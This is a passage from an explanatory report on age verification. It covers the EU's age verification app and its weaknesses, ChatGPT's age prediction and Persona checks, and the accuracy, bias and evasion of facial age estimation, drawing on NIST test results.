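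In the sample app, the phone itself checks the user's passport and face and reports the result. This keeps the passport data on the phone, but the European Commission acknowledges that the phone's owner can manipulate the check and that the issuer gets no independent evidence that it took place. The threat model therefore tells governments not to launch an app that works this way, and instead to use a national electronic ID or add a server that verifies the passport and face.

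The server solves the problem, but the issuer or its contractor then receives sensitive data, as Jumio did in Scotland. The Commission suggests that issuers discard images of documents as soon as they have issued the proofs, but Maria has to trust them to do so.

The blueprint also doesn't require a way to cancel individual proofs. If criminals stole an issuer's signing key, the Commission could remove the issuer from the trusted list, but websites would then reject its genuine proofs as well, as with a stolen key for COVID certificates. The Commission accepts this because a proof of age can't be used to open a bank account or sign a contract, and because all proofs expire within three months.

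### When an adult answers for a child

heise online's *EU age verification app* quotes Blazy's example of another weakness. Blazy downloads the app and proves that he is over 18. His nephew then takes the phone, unlocks the app and uses it to vouch for his own age.

The app asks for its own PIN or a fingerprint before each proof, so a child needs more than an adult's unlocked phone to pass as an adult. But the child may know the PIN or have a fingerprint stored on a shared phone. The European Commission admits that no app can fully distinguish between family members who share their codes.

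An adult can also set up the app on the child's phone. If they use a passport, the adult has to be present for the face check. A national electronic ID requires no face check on the phone, so the adult may only need to share login details. The child then chooses the PIN and can pass as an adult for three months without further help. Asking for the PIN before each proof does not prevent this, because the child knows it.

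A third possibility is relaying, where a child opens a website on one device and an adult somewhere else answers the age request with their own phone. Bednar (2026), in *EU Age Control*, calls this an attack that the protocol can't stop. Approov's *The Flaws in EU's Age Verification App* explains that security checks on the phone don't help because the app, phone, credential and signature are all genuine, but the adult using them isn't the person at the browser. Approov sells such checks, so it has no commercial reason to understate what they can do.

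The Commission replies that its preferred method checks whether the phone and the browser are near each other, which stops adults from answering remotely. This is a good defence, but the fallback for older browsers lacks it, and it can't stop an adult in the same room from helping. If a chatbot company checks each account only once, a minor needs an older friend's help for only a few seconds.

#### Anonymity hides repeated use

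The Commission is less concerned about an uncle who helps his nephew than about people who sell proofs to strangers. It argues that single-use proofs and limits on issuing make such sales impractical, which is true for ordinary proofs. A paid helper who approved one check a minute for eight hours would serve 480 teenagers a day and need 16 batches of 30 proofs, which an issuer would easily notice.

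Zero-knowledge proofs weaken this defence. The threat model applies the single-use rule only to ordinary proofs, because a phone can make any number of zero-knowledge proofs from the same credential. The helper might need only one batch, and the websites couldn't tell that all 480 proofs came from the same phone. The August revision improved privacy but made large-scale lending harder to detect.

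The app could count the proofs it generates and stop after, say, 20 a day. Counting them would send no information off the phone, so users would lose almost no privacy. The limit would not stop someone who managed to modify the app after receiving the credential.

#### What would each remedy cost?

| Measure | What it prevents | What still works | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device binding | Copying proofs to another phone | Lending the phone or relaying a request | Little, if a zero-knowledge proof hides the phone's key |
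| PIN or fingerprint at each use | A child using an adult's phone without the PIN | A child who knows the PIN or set it up | Little, if the fingerprint stays on the phone |
| Face match at each use | Most lending | An adult who helps in person | High, because every age check needs a face scan |
| Limits on issuing | One adult supplying many phones | One phone answering for many people | The issuer has to remember who enrolled and when |
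| A pseudonym for each website | One credential opening many accounts at a site | Lending to a few people | The site can link one person's accounts |

The EU app must keep its keys in the phone's secure chip if there is one, but the specification also allows phones without one, so device binding is weaker than it sounds. The Commission decided that excluding older phones would be worse than the risk that someone might copy proofs from them.

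It rejected face matching at each use as a disproportionate invasion of privacy. That decision is reasonable for a yes-or-no question about age. If Maria had to scan her face at every website, the credential would lose much of its advantage over facial age estimation.

Limits on issuing conflict with the aim of keeping no records, because an issuer can't notice that someone has enrolled on ten phones unless it has a record of the first nine. The threat model recommends pseudonymous logs kept for a limited time, which seems a fair compromise. The logs would show how often Maria enrolled but not which websites she visited.

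Pseudonyms, which Frigo and shelat proposed for Longfellow, would suit chatbots best because most chatbot users have an account. A company could allow three adult accounts per credential, so a helper couldn't use one credential to serve hundreds of customers. But if Maria kept a separate account for medical questions, the company could tell that both accounts belonged to the same adult. The threat model doesn't include pseudonyms among its measures.

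Pseudonyms would also be harder to add to the EU app than to a driving licence, because Maria's proofs change at least every three months and her pseudonym would have to stay the same. The issuer could do this by putting the same hidden number in each of her proofs. But an issuer that knew the number could work out her pseudonym at any website and look for it in the site's records, so the designers would also have to hide the number from the issuer.

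None of these measures would stop a parent who wants to help. A PIN is probably enough for ordinary families, since stricter checks would burden millions of adults and a determined teenager could still get around them. Preventing people from lending their credentials for money is worth more effort, because one lender could let in hundreds of minors.

### Who can't get a proof?

EDRi says the app would leave out people without identity documents, people without a suitable smartphone, and people who don't want to undergo facial recognition. The EFF is particularly concerned about refugees and homeless people, according to Creatives Unite's *The Commission Releases The Second Version of The Digital Age Verification Blueprint*.

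Neither organisation estimates how many people this would affect, and the Commission's threat model contains no estimate either. UK and US figures from earlier sections give some idea of the scale. About 2 percent of people over 70 in Great Britain had no photo ID, 20 percent of people over 55 in the UK had no smartphone in 2019, and 9 percent of American adults had no valid driving licence.

These figures can't be applied directly to the EU. Many EU countries issue identity cards to nearly all adult citizens, so fewer people there probably lack a document. Smartphone ownership has also risen since 2019. But even if only 2 percent of the EU's roughly 360 million adults couldn't enrol, that would be over 7 million people.

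The blueprint offers partial remedies. Someone who objects to a face scan can use a national electronic ID, and activation in person could help people whose passport has no readable chip. These routes are available only if governments provide them. Both still put the proof on a phone, and the app, unlike the COVID certificate, has no paper version.

The three-month limit makes exclusion worse. Maria will always be over 18, but she has to prove it to the issuer at least four times a year. The limit restricts lending and makes up for the lack of a cancellation system. Renewal will take most people minutes, but it is a serious obstacle for someone who needs a relative's help or a trip to an office each time, and they may well give up and take a face scan instead.

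### How much depends on Apple and Google?

The app relies on Apple and Google, which make the phones' operating systems, run the main app stores and control access to the phone's secure chip. Its threat model assumes that the operating system and browser are trustworthy.

Apple and Google also help decide which phones can receive proofs. In its *Going to Production* checklist, the European Commission tells governments to add a device check, such as Google's Play Integrity or Apple's App Attest, to every issuing process. The issuer can use these services to check whether a genuine app is running on an unmodified phone. Without such a check, someone could write a fake app that collected proofs and passed them on.

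Bednar objects that this excludes phones with alternative operating systems, such as Linux and GrapheneOS, a version of Android built for privacy and security. The published code is of limited use to owners of these phones, because changing even one bit of the app would make it fail the check. Bednar argues that, in practice, nobody could make a phone that works for age verification without Google's approval.

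That may be too pessimistic. The checklist also mentions checks of the phone's secure hardware, which don't have to go through Google's service, and says that some warning signs, such as a modified operating system, shouldn't lead to automatic rejection. A government that wanted to support GrapheneOS could probably do so, but one with little time before a deadline is likely to use the ready-made services from Apple and Google.

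The checks happen when the issuer sends the proofs, not when Maria uses them, so they don't need to reveal to Apple or Google which websites she visits. She still has to trust her phone's software not to record the requests that pass through it.

### Will it be available by the end of 2026?

*Commission Recommendation (EU) 2026/1035* (2026) asks all member states to offer an age verification app by 31 December 2026, either on its own or inside the EU wallet. They were supposed to send the European Commission their plans by 30 June. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the recommendation is not binding, so a country that misses the date faces no penalty under it.

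In November 2026 the European Commission still listed seven countries as pilots that had yet to make the system available.

| Country | Latest reported status |
|---|---|
| Denmark, France | Pilot; instructions for testing with the national apps available in November 2026 |
| Greece, Italy, Spain | Pilot; among the first to adapt the blueprint in 2025 |
| Cyprus, Ireland | Pilot |
| Austria | Already had an age check with zero-knowledge proofs in April 2026, according to heise online |
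| Germany | An expert panel was to make recommendations on child safety first, as of April 2026 |
| Belgium, Estonia | Resisted adoption in October 2025, according to Biometric Update |
| The other 16 | Some are working on an app; the Commission doesn't name them |

Some of the pilot countries may launch in December, but the target of an app in all 27 member states looks out of reach. The Commission is also still working out what issuers and apps must do to get onto its trusted lists, and who will maintain the list of accepted zero-knowledge proof programs.

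The apps that governments release may differ from the blueprint. According to EDRi, several governments don't intend to follow the specification, and the Danish app contains closed code that runs on the user's phone, so outsiders can't properly check whether the app deletes used proofs or keeps a list of visited websites. EDRi also reports that Belgium is considering requiring people to provide their legal identity to access social media, and that Austria is considering the same for video platforms. Zero-knowledge proofs of age would be pointless under such rules, because the website would get the user's name anyway.

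Denmark is also an example of how the credential could improve privacy. Since October 2024, Danish web shops that sell alcohol or tobacco have needed an effective age check. Most use the national login, MitID, which discloses far more than the customer's age, according to Partisia, a company that sells an alternative. Its product instead uses an "over 18" proof from the Danish ID app AltID, so the shop doesn't receive a name, date of birth or national identity number.

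Chatbot companies have less reason to hurry than these shops, since they can use other methods or give everyone the restricted version. CNA's *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026) reports that the Commission also wants to use the app for the EU's planned ban on social media for children under 13. If that happens, many more people will have the app, and chatbot companies will be able to accept it more easily.

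## ChatGPT's age prediction

OpenAI uses a machine-learning model to predict whether ChatGPT users are under 18 from their accounts and the way they use them, so it doesn't ask most users for a credential, a selfie or an identity card. The company described its plan in September 2025, a few weeks after Adam Raine's parents sued it. It wrote in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that it puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these conflict. OpenAI began the rollout on 20 January 2026, and the EU was due to follow within weeks.

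### How an adult ends up in the teen version

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists four signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, usage patterns over time, and the age the user stated. The company's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about. OpenAI doesn't say on either page how much each signal counts.

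Suppose Maria, who is 34, opens an account with her real date of birth and mostly uses ChatGPT in the afternoon to help her younger brother with his homework.

1. The model estimates whether she is under 18. Her stated birth date is only one signal, so the model can overrule it.
2. If the estimate is under 18, or OpenAI isn't confident either way, she gets the teen version.
3. Her account keeps working, but OpenAI sends her an email and a prompt to verify her age.
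4. She can ignore the prompt, or she can take a live selfie or photograph an identity document for Persona, a company that checks ages and identities. In some countries Persona may ask for both.
5. If Persona confirms that she is an adult, OpenAI lifts the restrictions and stops predicting her age.

The model can change its estimate at any time, so ChatGPT may move someone to the teen version after they have used the adult version for a year.

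Since August 2026 the teen version has been called ChatGPT for Teens. It shows less content with graphic violence or extreme dieting, and it is supposed to avoid romantic language and never imply that it has feelings. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said it "shouldn't call itself a friend" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*). The teen version has no advertising, so OpenAI may lose revenue when it moves free users to it.

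Users who say they are between 13 and 17 go straight to this version, as OpenAI explains in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The prediction is therefore mainly needed to find teenagers who gave an adult's birth date.

OpenAI also removes the teen protections from an account when it concludes that the user has turned 18. It tells the teenager about a week beforehand, and it tells any parent with a linked account. If OpenAI is wrong, the teenager can prove to Persona that they are still a minor. A parent can't do this for them, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. A 15-year-old who wants the adult version has no reason to correct the mistake.

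Italy is an exception, because users there must verify their age to continue using ChatGPT. People who missed the deadline and lost their accounts can get them back by verifying their age through the payment company Stripe. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* says that this check doesn't change which version of ChatGPT they get. An adult whose restored account is in the teen version must complete a second check, with Persona, to leave that version.

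### What Persona and OpenAI receive

Persona sends OpenAI a date of birth or an estimated age, which is more than a yes or no, but OpenAI doesn't receive the selfie or the picture of the ID. Persona describes the same arrangement for another client, Reddit, which gets the date of birth after an ID check and the estimated age after a selfie.

The table combines OpenAI's help pages with OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) and Persona's *Processor Privacy Policy* (2026).

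| Data | Who receives it | How long they keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | OpenAI | Usually until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; longer for legal or security reasons |
| Selfie or picture of an ID | Persona | Up to 7 days after the check |
| Scan of the face's geometry | Persona | Deleted at once by default, but a client can ask for longer |
| Network address, device details and rough location | Persona, and OpenAI through its own logs | Persona: as for the face scan; OpenAI: no fixed period |
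| Date of birth or estimated age | OpenAI | No fixed period |
| ID data from the Italian recovery route | Stripe | Deleted immediately after the check, according to OpenAI's *What happens after I submit my ID for age verification* |

By default, Persona deletes all personal data as soon as it has a result, so OpenAI's seven-day limit is the weaker promise. The reason may be that Persona lets clients keep some data longer to investigate fraud. The policy also lets Persona consult other sources during an age check, such as mobile phone companies and credit bureaus. Not every check involves these sources, but a user who agrees to a selfie may not expect Persona to consult them. Persona promises not to train AI on any of this data. The UK's data protection regulator objected to that use of data in the Scottish COVID app.

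The passport picture should therefore be gone within a week, while Maria's conversations may stay on OpenAI's servers for years.

### How often is the prediction wrong?

OpenAI gives no error rate in its announcements or help pages. The best-known figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported in March 2026 that the system had at times classed about 12 percent of minors as adults. *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* (The Decoder) and *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* (Keegan) repeat this figure. About 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week, so a 12 percent error rate would put about 12 million of them in the adult version.

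This figure may be too high if many of the 100 million had given their real age. OpenAI doesn't need to predict their ages, and if they made up half of the total, a 12 percent error rate among the rest would affect 6 million users. Neither report makes clear which group the percentage describes.

There is no published figure for how often ChatGPT mistakes adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults, including paying subscribers, who were put in the teen version, but complaints can't show how common this is. ChatGPT had over 1 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Subtracting the 100 million minors leaves about 900 million adults, a rough estimate because the two figures come from different months.

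| Group | Weekly users | Error rate | People in the wrong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 100 million | 12% (reported) | 12 million |
| Adults | 900 million (assumed) | 1% (assumed) | 9 million |
| Adults | 900 million (assumed) | 5% (assumed) | 45 million |

At a 5 percent error rate, about a third of the people in the teen version would be adults (45 million adults and 88 million minors). Those adults would have to choose between accepting the restrictions and submitting to a selfie or ID check. TechRadar quotes some users who would rather cancel their subscriptions than send a selfie.

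Repeated predictions can increase the chance that an adult is wrongly placed in the teen version. If that chance were 1 percent each month, and the months were independent, the chance of it happening at least once in a year would be about 11 percent. The real figure is probably lower, because most people's habits don't change much from month to month.

The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives a second internal figure, an error rate of about 10 percent, without specifying whether it refers to minors, adults or both. If it covered all users, and 12 percent of minors were misclassified, then about 88 million adults, or almost 10 percent of adults, would be in the wrong version of ChatGPT. The figure may equally well be a later or rounded version of the Journal's.

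#### The delays to "adult mode"

These errors mattered to OpenAI because it wanted to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced this "adult mode" in October 2025 and planned to launch it in December. OpenAI moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026, as ARY News' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* reported, and postponed it again in early March. Later that month the company put the plan on hold indefinitely, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). In September adult mode still had no launch date (Crítica, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, 2026).

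Age prediction was only one of the reasons for the delay. OpenAI's advisers on wellbeing unanimously opposed the erotica feature, investors saw little profit in it, and engineers had trouble training a model to write erotica without also producing illegal scenarios. The delay reduces the harm from each age-prediction error. A 14-year-old whom the system takes for an adult still misses the protections of the teen version, but doesn't get an erotic chatbot.

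#### A test in autumn 2026

*ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes how Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tried to get ChatGPT to classify users as teenagers. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults. They wrote about starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually stated several times that they were 13. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged the stated age, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

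The test can't provide an error rate. The testers were pretending to be 13, and their hours of use or other habits may have looked like an adult's. The system might also have switched the accounts to the teen version after a longer period. But a user who repeatedly states that they are 13 should be an easy case. The result is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise to choose the teen version when the system isn't confident, unless the model heavily weights the birth date entered at registration.

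OpenAI disputed the institute's wider report, objecting that much of the testing may have taken place before parental controls were fully active (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). This objection doesn't explain why accounts stayed in the adult version. ABC News also reports that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies it evaluates.

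Before the test, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how well OpenAI detects teenagers who gave a false age or aren't logged in. Someone who isn't logged in has no account history, so most of the signals on OpenAI's list are missing.

### Is inference better for privacy?

The argument for inferring age is that most people don't have to provide anything new. OpenAI already stores their conversations and monitors them for fraud and misuse. Adults with no passport, driving licence or suitable phone can use the full version, as long as the model correctly classifies them as adults. Only adults wrongly classified as minors have to decide whether to show Persona their face or ID. If 9 million people showed one of these over a year, at an even rate, Persona would hold pictures of about 170,000 of them at any one time. Checking all 900 million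 adults would put far more pictures at risk of a leak.

To predict age, OpenAI analyses private conversations, which can cover illnesses, debts and relationships, for a purpose most users didn't have in mind. Unlike a single ID check, age prediction continues until the account is verified. New York's rule that a company must delete age-check data immediately after an attempt will be hard to apply to such a continuous process.

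Users can't check the analysis either. The settings show Maria her age group but not the reason for it. OpenAI promises in its privacy policy not to use sensitive data to infer characteristics about people, and its help page mentions only "general topics", but outsiders can't tell which topics the model excludes as sensitive.

Lueks and colleagues' warning that inference encourages companies to collect more data also applies here. A user who regularly deletes conversations may leave the model with less data for estimating their age. If OpenAI then defaults to the teen version, the adults who are most careful about their privacy could be the most likely to face a selfie check.

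OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once Persona has verified it. But the verification option doesn't appear in the settings of accounts that OpenAI already treats as adult. These users can email the company to object, but apparently can't stop the prediction by verifying their age. Even if they could, they would have to give Persona a picture of their face or ID to stop OpenAI from analysing their conversations to predict their age.

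The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) quotes Europe's data protection authorities as saying that age assurance "must be the least intrusive possible". If the model correctly identifies a user as an adult, age prediction is probably less intrusive than a passport upload. It is more intrusive than a credential that reveals only "over 18", if the user already has one.

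Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* criticizes the fallback as ordinary biometric age verification in "camouflage". This is fair for the flagged adults, because for them the prediction only determines whether they have to take a face scan or show an ID.

### What would an anonymous proof add?

A zero-knowledge proof of age can hide Maria's identity from OpenAI only if the company doesn't already know it. OpenAI asks for a name, contact details and a date of birth when someone opens an account, and collects payment details from subscribers. It also logs network addresses and devices. Her conversations may identify her too, for instance if she asks for help with her CV.

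| How Maria uses ChatGPT | What OpenAI has anyway | What the proof would spare her |
|---|---|---|
| Paid account in her own name | Name, email address, payment details and conversations | Showing Persona her face or ID, and confirming her exact birth date |
| Free account under an invented name | Email address, network address, device details and conversations | The same, and giving anyone a document that ties her real name to the account |
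| Without logging in | Network address, device details and the current conversation | The same, and having to open an account to prove her age |

For the paid account, the proof reduces the amount of new data but doesn't make Maria anonymous. A court that wants her conversations can order OpenAI to find them by her name or card, without using any credential. It also makes little difference whether she uses a zero-knowledge proof or one of the EU app's ordinary single-use proofs, since OpenAI already has her name.

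The difference is much larger for the account with an invented name, because an issuer that had kept copies of the ordinary proofs could help identify the user. With a zero-knowledge proof, OpenAI might still identify her from her network address or what she writes, but the age check wouldn't make that easier.

Proof of age would be most useful for people who don't log in, because OpenAI has no account history to guess their age from. The company could give them the teen version by default and let them show proof to get the full one. But they would have to show it again each time, because they have no account to store the result.

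A better age check doesn't protect the conversations themselves. A user who worries that OpenAI might give their conversations to the police gains more from deleting them or using a service that doesn't store them.

### One proof per account or one per session?

If each account requires only one proof of age, Maria approves a request once and OpenAI records that the account belongs to an adult. This is convenient and creates very little data, but her brother can use the account whenever she leaves it open, and a teenager with their own account needs an adult's help only once to pass the check.

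OpenAI's current system already has this weakness. The company stops predicting a user's age after verification, so if an adult verifies an account for a child, the account could keep its adult status no matter how childish the conversations become. OpenAI could fix this by continuing to predict the ages of verified users, but then adults could no longer avoid the analysis by verifying their age.

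Requiring a proof for every session would make borrowing harder, because the helper would have to be available each time. But someone who opens ChatGPT three times a day would have to approve over 1,000 requests a year and would use up a batch of the EU app's ordinary proofs in ten days. Zero-knowledge proofs wouldn't run out, but the sessions still wouldn't be anonymous, because the account links them.

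One proof of age per account therefore seems sufficient for a chatbot without erotic content. OpenAI could ask for another after a password reset or a login from a new device, when someone else is more likely to be using the account. This would not require reading any conversations.

### A credential before Persona, or next to it?

OpenAI could replace the prediction with a credential and send everyone who doesn't have one to Persona. It would then no longer analyze conversations to estimate age, and teenagers could no longer get the adult version just by entering a false birth date. But few people have a suitable credential yet. If one in five adults had one, 720 million of the assumed 900 million would have to show Persona their face or ID to get the adult version. If the prediction wrongly flagged 5 percent of adults, only 45 million would. Replacing the prediction would therefore send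 fewer adults to Persona only if more than 95 percent had a credential.

If OpenAI instead offered the credential alongside Persona, it would help immediately, because OpenAI wouldn't have to wait until most people had a wallet. Maria could verify her age with a selfie, an ID or the credential. If one in five of the 45 million wrongly flagged adults used the credential, 9 million fewer people would send Persona a picture. OpenAI would have to accept the proofs, which its help pages don't currently list as an option.

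OpenAI could also let any adult, including those it already treats as adults, switch off the prediction by showing proof of age. People who object to the analysis could then avoid it without submitting a picture of their face. The drawback, again, is that a teenager could borrow an adult's phone and use the proof on it to turn off the system that might otherwise have identified them as a minor.

### Other chatbots

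It is less clear how Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Character.AI now check their chatbot users' ages. YouTube and Instagram also use tools that infer age, according to TechRadar, and adults there have complained about being taken for children. OpenAI has changed its methods. In October 2025 it still used Yoti for selfie and ID checks, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

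The centre was more worried about smaller companies, which receive less scrutiny and have more reason to make money from the data. At the time, Character.AI's terms allowed it to share user data with advertising partners. A credential would suit such companies because advertisers can do very little with the fact that someone is over 18, while a date of birth or a profile built from private conversations is worth considerably more to them.

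## Facial age estimation: test results, evasion and leaks

ChatGPT users whom OpenAI's model classifies as minors can prove their age with a selfie, and on many other services a selfie is the first check for everyone. Facial age estimation is the main competitor to age credentials because it needs no document, wallet or issuer. It is also much less precise than a credential, which relies on a recorded date of birth. Face scans are typically about three years off, and services compensate by turning away most of their youngest adult users.

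### From a face to an age

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining facial age estimation*, divides the process into four steps:

1. Software finds the face in the picture.
2. A liveness check tests whether a real person is in front of the camera, rather than a photo or a recording.
3. A neural network turns the pixels into an age, such as 23.4.
4. The service compares this age with its pass mark and lets the user in or asks for another check.

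Developers train the network on photos of people whose ages they know, adjusting it until its estimates come close to the real ages. Face recognition, by contrast, compares two pictures to decide whether they show the same person. Age estimation needs only one picture, which the service can delete as soon as it has the estimate, although the method does not require it to.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run the most detailed public tests. For *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (2024), Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues ran developers' algorithms on about eleven million photos from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests. They also used nearly 2,000 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself in the same pose almost every day since 2000. Even the steadiest algorithms' estimates of his age varied from day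 to day, with a standard deviation of about two years. In a one-minute video of another man, the estimated age changed when he talked, smiled or took off his glasses.

The algorithms also overestimated Kalina's age by about five years, often for the whole period. Another selfie doesn't correct such a consistent error, so an adult whose age is always underestimated will keep failing the check, even in good light.

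### Why the pass mark is often 25

Suppose a model's estimates are right on average and its errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with an average size of three years. The standard deviation is then about 3.8 years. A 17-year-old passes a threshold of 18 if the model overestimates their age by at least one year, which happens about 40 percent of the time. To pass a threshold of 25, they need an overestimate of at least eight years, which happens about 2 percent of the time.

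| Real age | Passes a mark of 18 | Passes a mark of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 21% | 0.4% |
| 17 | 40% | 2% |
| 18 | 50% | 3% |
| 20 | 70% | 9% |
| 22 | 86% | 21% |
| 25 | 97% | 50% |
| 30 | over 99% | 91% |

A mark of 18 is therefore almost useless for keeping out 17-year-olds, and according to Rijo a mark of 25 has become standard where the legal limit is 18. But young adults often fail the higher mark. A 22-year-old fails it about 79 percent of the time, while Maria, who is 34, fails it less than 1 percent.

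The service then sends the 22-year-old to a fallback check, which may use a scan of an identity document, a credit card, a query to their mobile phone company or a digital wallet. Some young adults have no suitable document, which is also a problem with the EU app. Chatbot users can usually skip the fallback, but adults who do so stay on the restricted version meant for children because they look too young.

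Better software can't solve this problem, because even a perfect model with a mark of 25 would turn away everyone aged 18 to 24. That is 13 percent of adults under NIST's method, which gives every age from 18 to 71 equal weight. The table compares this figure with three algorithms in the August 2025 edition of the NIST report, tested on photos from immigration offices.

| Algorithm | 17-year-olds accepted, mark of 25 | 17-year-olds accepted, mark of 28 | Adults turned away, mark of 25 | Adults turned away, mark of 28 |
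|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula | 2.4% | 0.5% | 12.6% | 19.0% |
| Incode | 5.3% | 1.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% |
| Yoti | 6.7% | 1.9% | 9.2% | 15.2% |
| Perfect model | 0% | 0% | 13.0% | 18.5% |

Yoti's algorithm turns away fewer adults than a perfect model would because it estimates that some people under 25 are older than that. The same tendency lets in more minors. Chatbot users are probably younger on average than the adults in NIST's test, whose ages are evenly spread, so a chatbot company with a threshold of 25 should expect to turn away a larger share of adults than these percentages.

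The bell curve also underestimates how many minors pass. Regula's average error for people aged 18 to 24 was 2.2 years on these photos. With normally distributed errors of that size, about 0.2 percent of 17-year-olds would pass a mark of 25, but 2.4 percent did. Large overestimates are evidently more common than the curve predicts, partly because errors are larger for some groups. Hanaoka and colleagues warn that average error doesn't measure how many estimates are far too high, so it is the wrong figure for judging an age check.

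### How accurate are the newest algorithms?

The technology has improved since NIST's first tests in 2014, when the most accurate algorithm would pass a 17-year-old as 21 in 29 percent of cases. On the visa photos from that year, the lowest average error fell from 4.3 to 3.1 years by 2024.

Algorithms still differ widely in accuracy. In the August 2025 results, average errors for people aged 18 to 24 ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years on the immigration office photos. The weakest algorithm accepted 52 percent of 17-year-olds at a threshold of 25. A law that permits "facial age estimation" without setting a maximum error rate allows the use of any of these algorithms.

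Accuracy also depends on the quality of the picture. Yoti's average error rose from 3.3 years on the office photos to 4.3 on border photos, which officers take with a webcam. NIST's *daon_001*, a results page for one algorithm, describes the border photos as often badly lit and taken at an angle, with an average of only 38 pixels between the eyes. A selfie taken on an old laptop in a dark bedroom may be closer to these than to an official portrait. NIST has since added a comparison of errors by the distance between the eyes, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*.

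In May 2026 an algorithm from the German company Dermalog had the lowest false acceptance rate at a pass mark of 25: 1.7 percent, plus or minus one percentage point. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported this result and falling average errors among the newest entries. NIST updated its results again on 29 July. No algorithm is best for every purpose. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, points out that the ranking changes with the pass mark, the image resolution and the people in the photos.

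These figures are for prototypes that developers chose to submit. NIST runs them on stored photos of people who weren't trying to look older, and it doesn't test liveness checks.

### Differences by sex and region of birth

NIST compares six regions of birth as a rough stand-in for ethnicity. Its "East Africa", for example, covers Ethiopia, Kenya, Somalia, Sudan and Tanzania. NIST doesn't measure skin tone, because it considers estimates from photos technically unreliable and expects algorithms to react to many other features as well, such as cheekbones and eyebrows.

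The table shows how many 17-year-olds passed a mark of 25 in the August 2025 results.

| Group | Regula | Incode | Yoti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls born in East Africa | 7% | 11% | 11% |
| Girls born in East Asia | 1.3% | 7% | 12% |
| Girls born in Eastern Europe | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Boys born in East Africa | 0.3% | 2% | 1.2% |
| Boys born in East Asia | 0.2% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| Boys born in Eastern Europe | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |

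Some of these groups are small, and the margins of error reach three percentage points. But the difference between girls and boys is too consistent to be chance. Among all 14- to 17-year-olds, 30 of the 33 algorithms accepted girls more often than boys at this mark. Yoti's accepted 5.6 percent of girls and 0.8 percent of boys.

Some regional gaps were much larger in weaker algorithms. One from Neurotechnology accepted 84 percent of 17-year-old boys born in West Africa and 6 percent of those born in Eastern Europe. A service that used it would give the first group little protection. An average over all users could hide this if few of them came from West Africa.

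The girls in the table are less protected than the boys because they are more likely to get through. The same tendency to overestimate women's ages can help adult women pass. According to Biometric Update, an Entrust algorithm that entered the tests in May 2026 wrongly rejected 6.0 percent of women and 12.8 percent of men.

The gaps are narrowing, at least among the best algorithms. In February 2026, a new algorithm from the American company ROC had average errors of 2.9 years for West African women and 2.5 years for West African men, the lowest of any algorithm tested for both groups (Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*). Companies using older software don't benefit from this until they update it.

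### Australia and Roblox

Australia has barred children under 16 from major social media platforms since 10 December 2025, as Lueks and colleagues note. Before that, the government paid for the Age Assurance Technology Trial, which examined dozens of products. The trial's final report concluded in 2025 that age checks could work and protect privacy, but that no single method suited every service. It also found that some providers, without being told to, were building tools to retrace how individual users had proved their age, in case regulators or the police asked later. Deleting the picture after a face scan protects privacy much less if the provider keeps such a record.

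An age limit of 16 is harder to enforce with face scans than one of 18. Many 16-year-olds have no photo ID to use instead, and a safety margin of several years would turn away nearly everyone the law allows in. According to Rijo, the British regulator Ofcom considers current techniques reasonably good at telling adults from minors but says far fewer products can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old.

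The gaming platform Roblox has an even harder task. In January 2026 it began to require an age check, typically a face scan, from users worldwide who want to chat. It sorts them into six age groups, such as 13 to 15, and mostly limits chat to people of similar age. Even if errors among teenagers averaged only two years, a model would put fewer than half of 14-year-olds in the right group. Raising a pass mark doesn't help, because mistaking a child for an adult or an adult for a child can let adults and children chat with each other. A chatbot company has an easier task, since putting an adult in the teen version endangers nobody else.

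### How easily can users fool a face scan?

NIST's figures apply only if users show their own face. Lavermicocca and colleagues tested what happens when they don't. In November 2025 they took the 100 most visited adult sites in each of four countries and removed duplicates and sites without explicit material of their own, leaving 154 sites.

| Country | Sites with an age check | Sites offering a face scan |
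|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 69 of 154 | 60 |
| France | 38 of 154 | 36 |
| Germany | 7 of 154 | 6 |
| Italy | 4 of 154 | 3 |

Most sites in the three EU countries had no age check, although the law required one. The sites that did check nearly always used a face scan. None used a national electronic ID.

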